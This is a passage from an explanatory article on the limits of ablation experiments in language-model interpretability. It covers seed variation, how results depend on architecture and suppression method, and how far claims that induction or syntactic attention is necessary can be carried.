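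Şahin and colleagues compared the HAPAX and ordinary models item by item on up to 5,000 examples per task, and calculated their confidence intervals over those examples. This can establish that two finished networks differ on a task, but not that two new networks trained in the same ways would differ in the same direction. Training with additional seeds therefore matters more than testing each network on more examples.

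Networks trained from different seeds in an experiment usually share the same architecture, data and training settings, so they are less varied than they look. If one of those choices makes compensation impossible, even twenty networks will all fail to compensate, and the result will seem more general than it is.

### How far a claim of necessity can go

Even a well-controlled result establishes necessity only for one architecture, one dataset, one training budget and one kind of suppression. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion. Leaving out position embeddings ruined masked models but hardly affected left-to-right ones. In small Pythia models, the share of repeated passages in the data determined whether induction formed at all. With longer training, an apparent failure can turn out to be a delay. If Singh and colleagues had stopped training their single-head networks early,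 the networks would have appeared to fail.

How a network can compensate depends on how the structure is suppressed. A head held at zero contributes nothing, while a penalized head can still compute something slightly different. A network trained without position embeddings from the start may do worse than one that loses them late in training. So two researchers could suppress the same structure and correctly report opposite results.

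A mathematical proof can establish more than any number of training runs, but only for networks that meet its assumptions. It may show that a network can't represent a solution, which is different from showing that training won't find one. Most claims of necessity in this field are about training, and the evidence for those claims is experimental.

Şahin and colleagues say their results concern only whether certain capabilities can emerge with less reward for copying. They leave larger models, longer training and other ways of masking to later work. The BERT experiment was also limited to one model size, one kind of penalty, and text from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and Chen and colleagues analyzed only the first 300,000 steps of training. Harm to grammar in that setting doesn't show that every language model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar.
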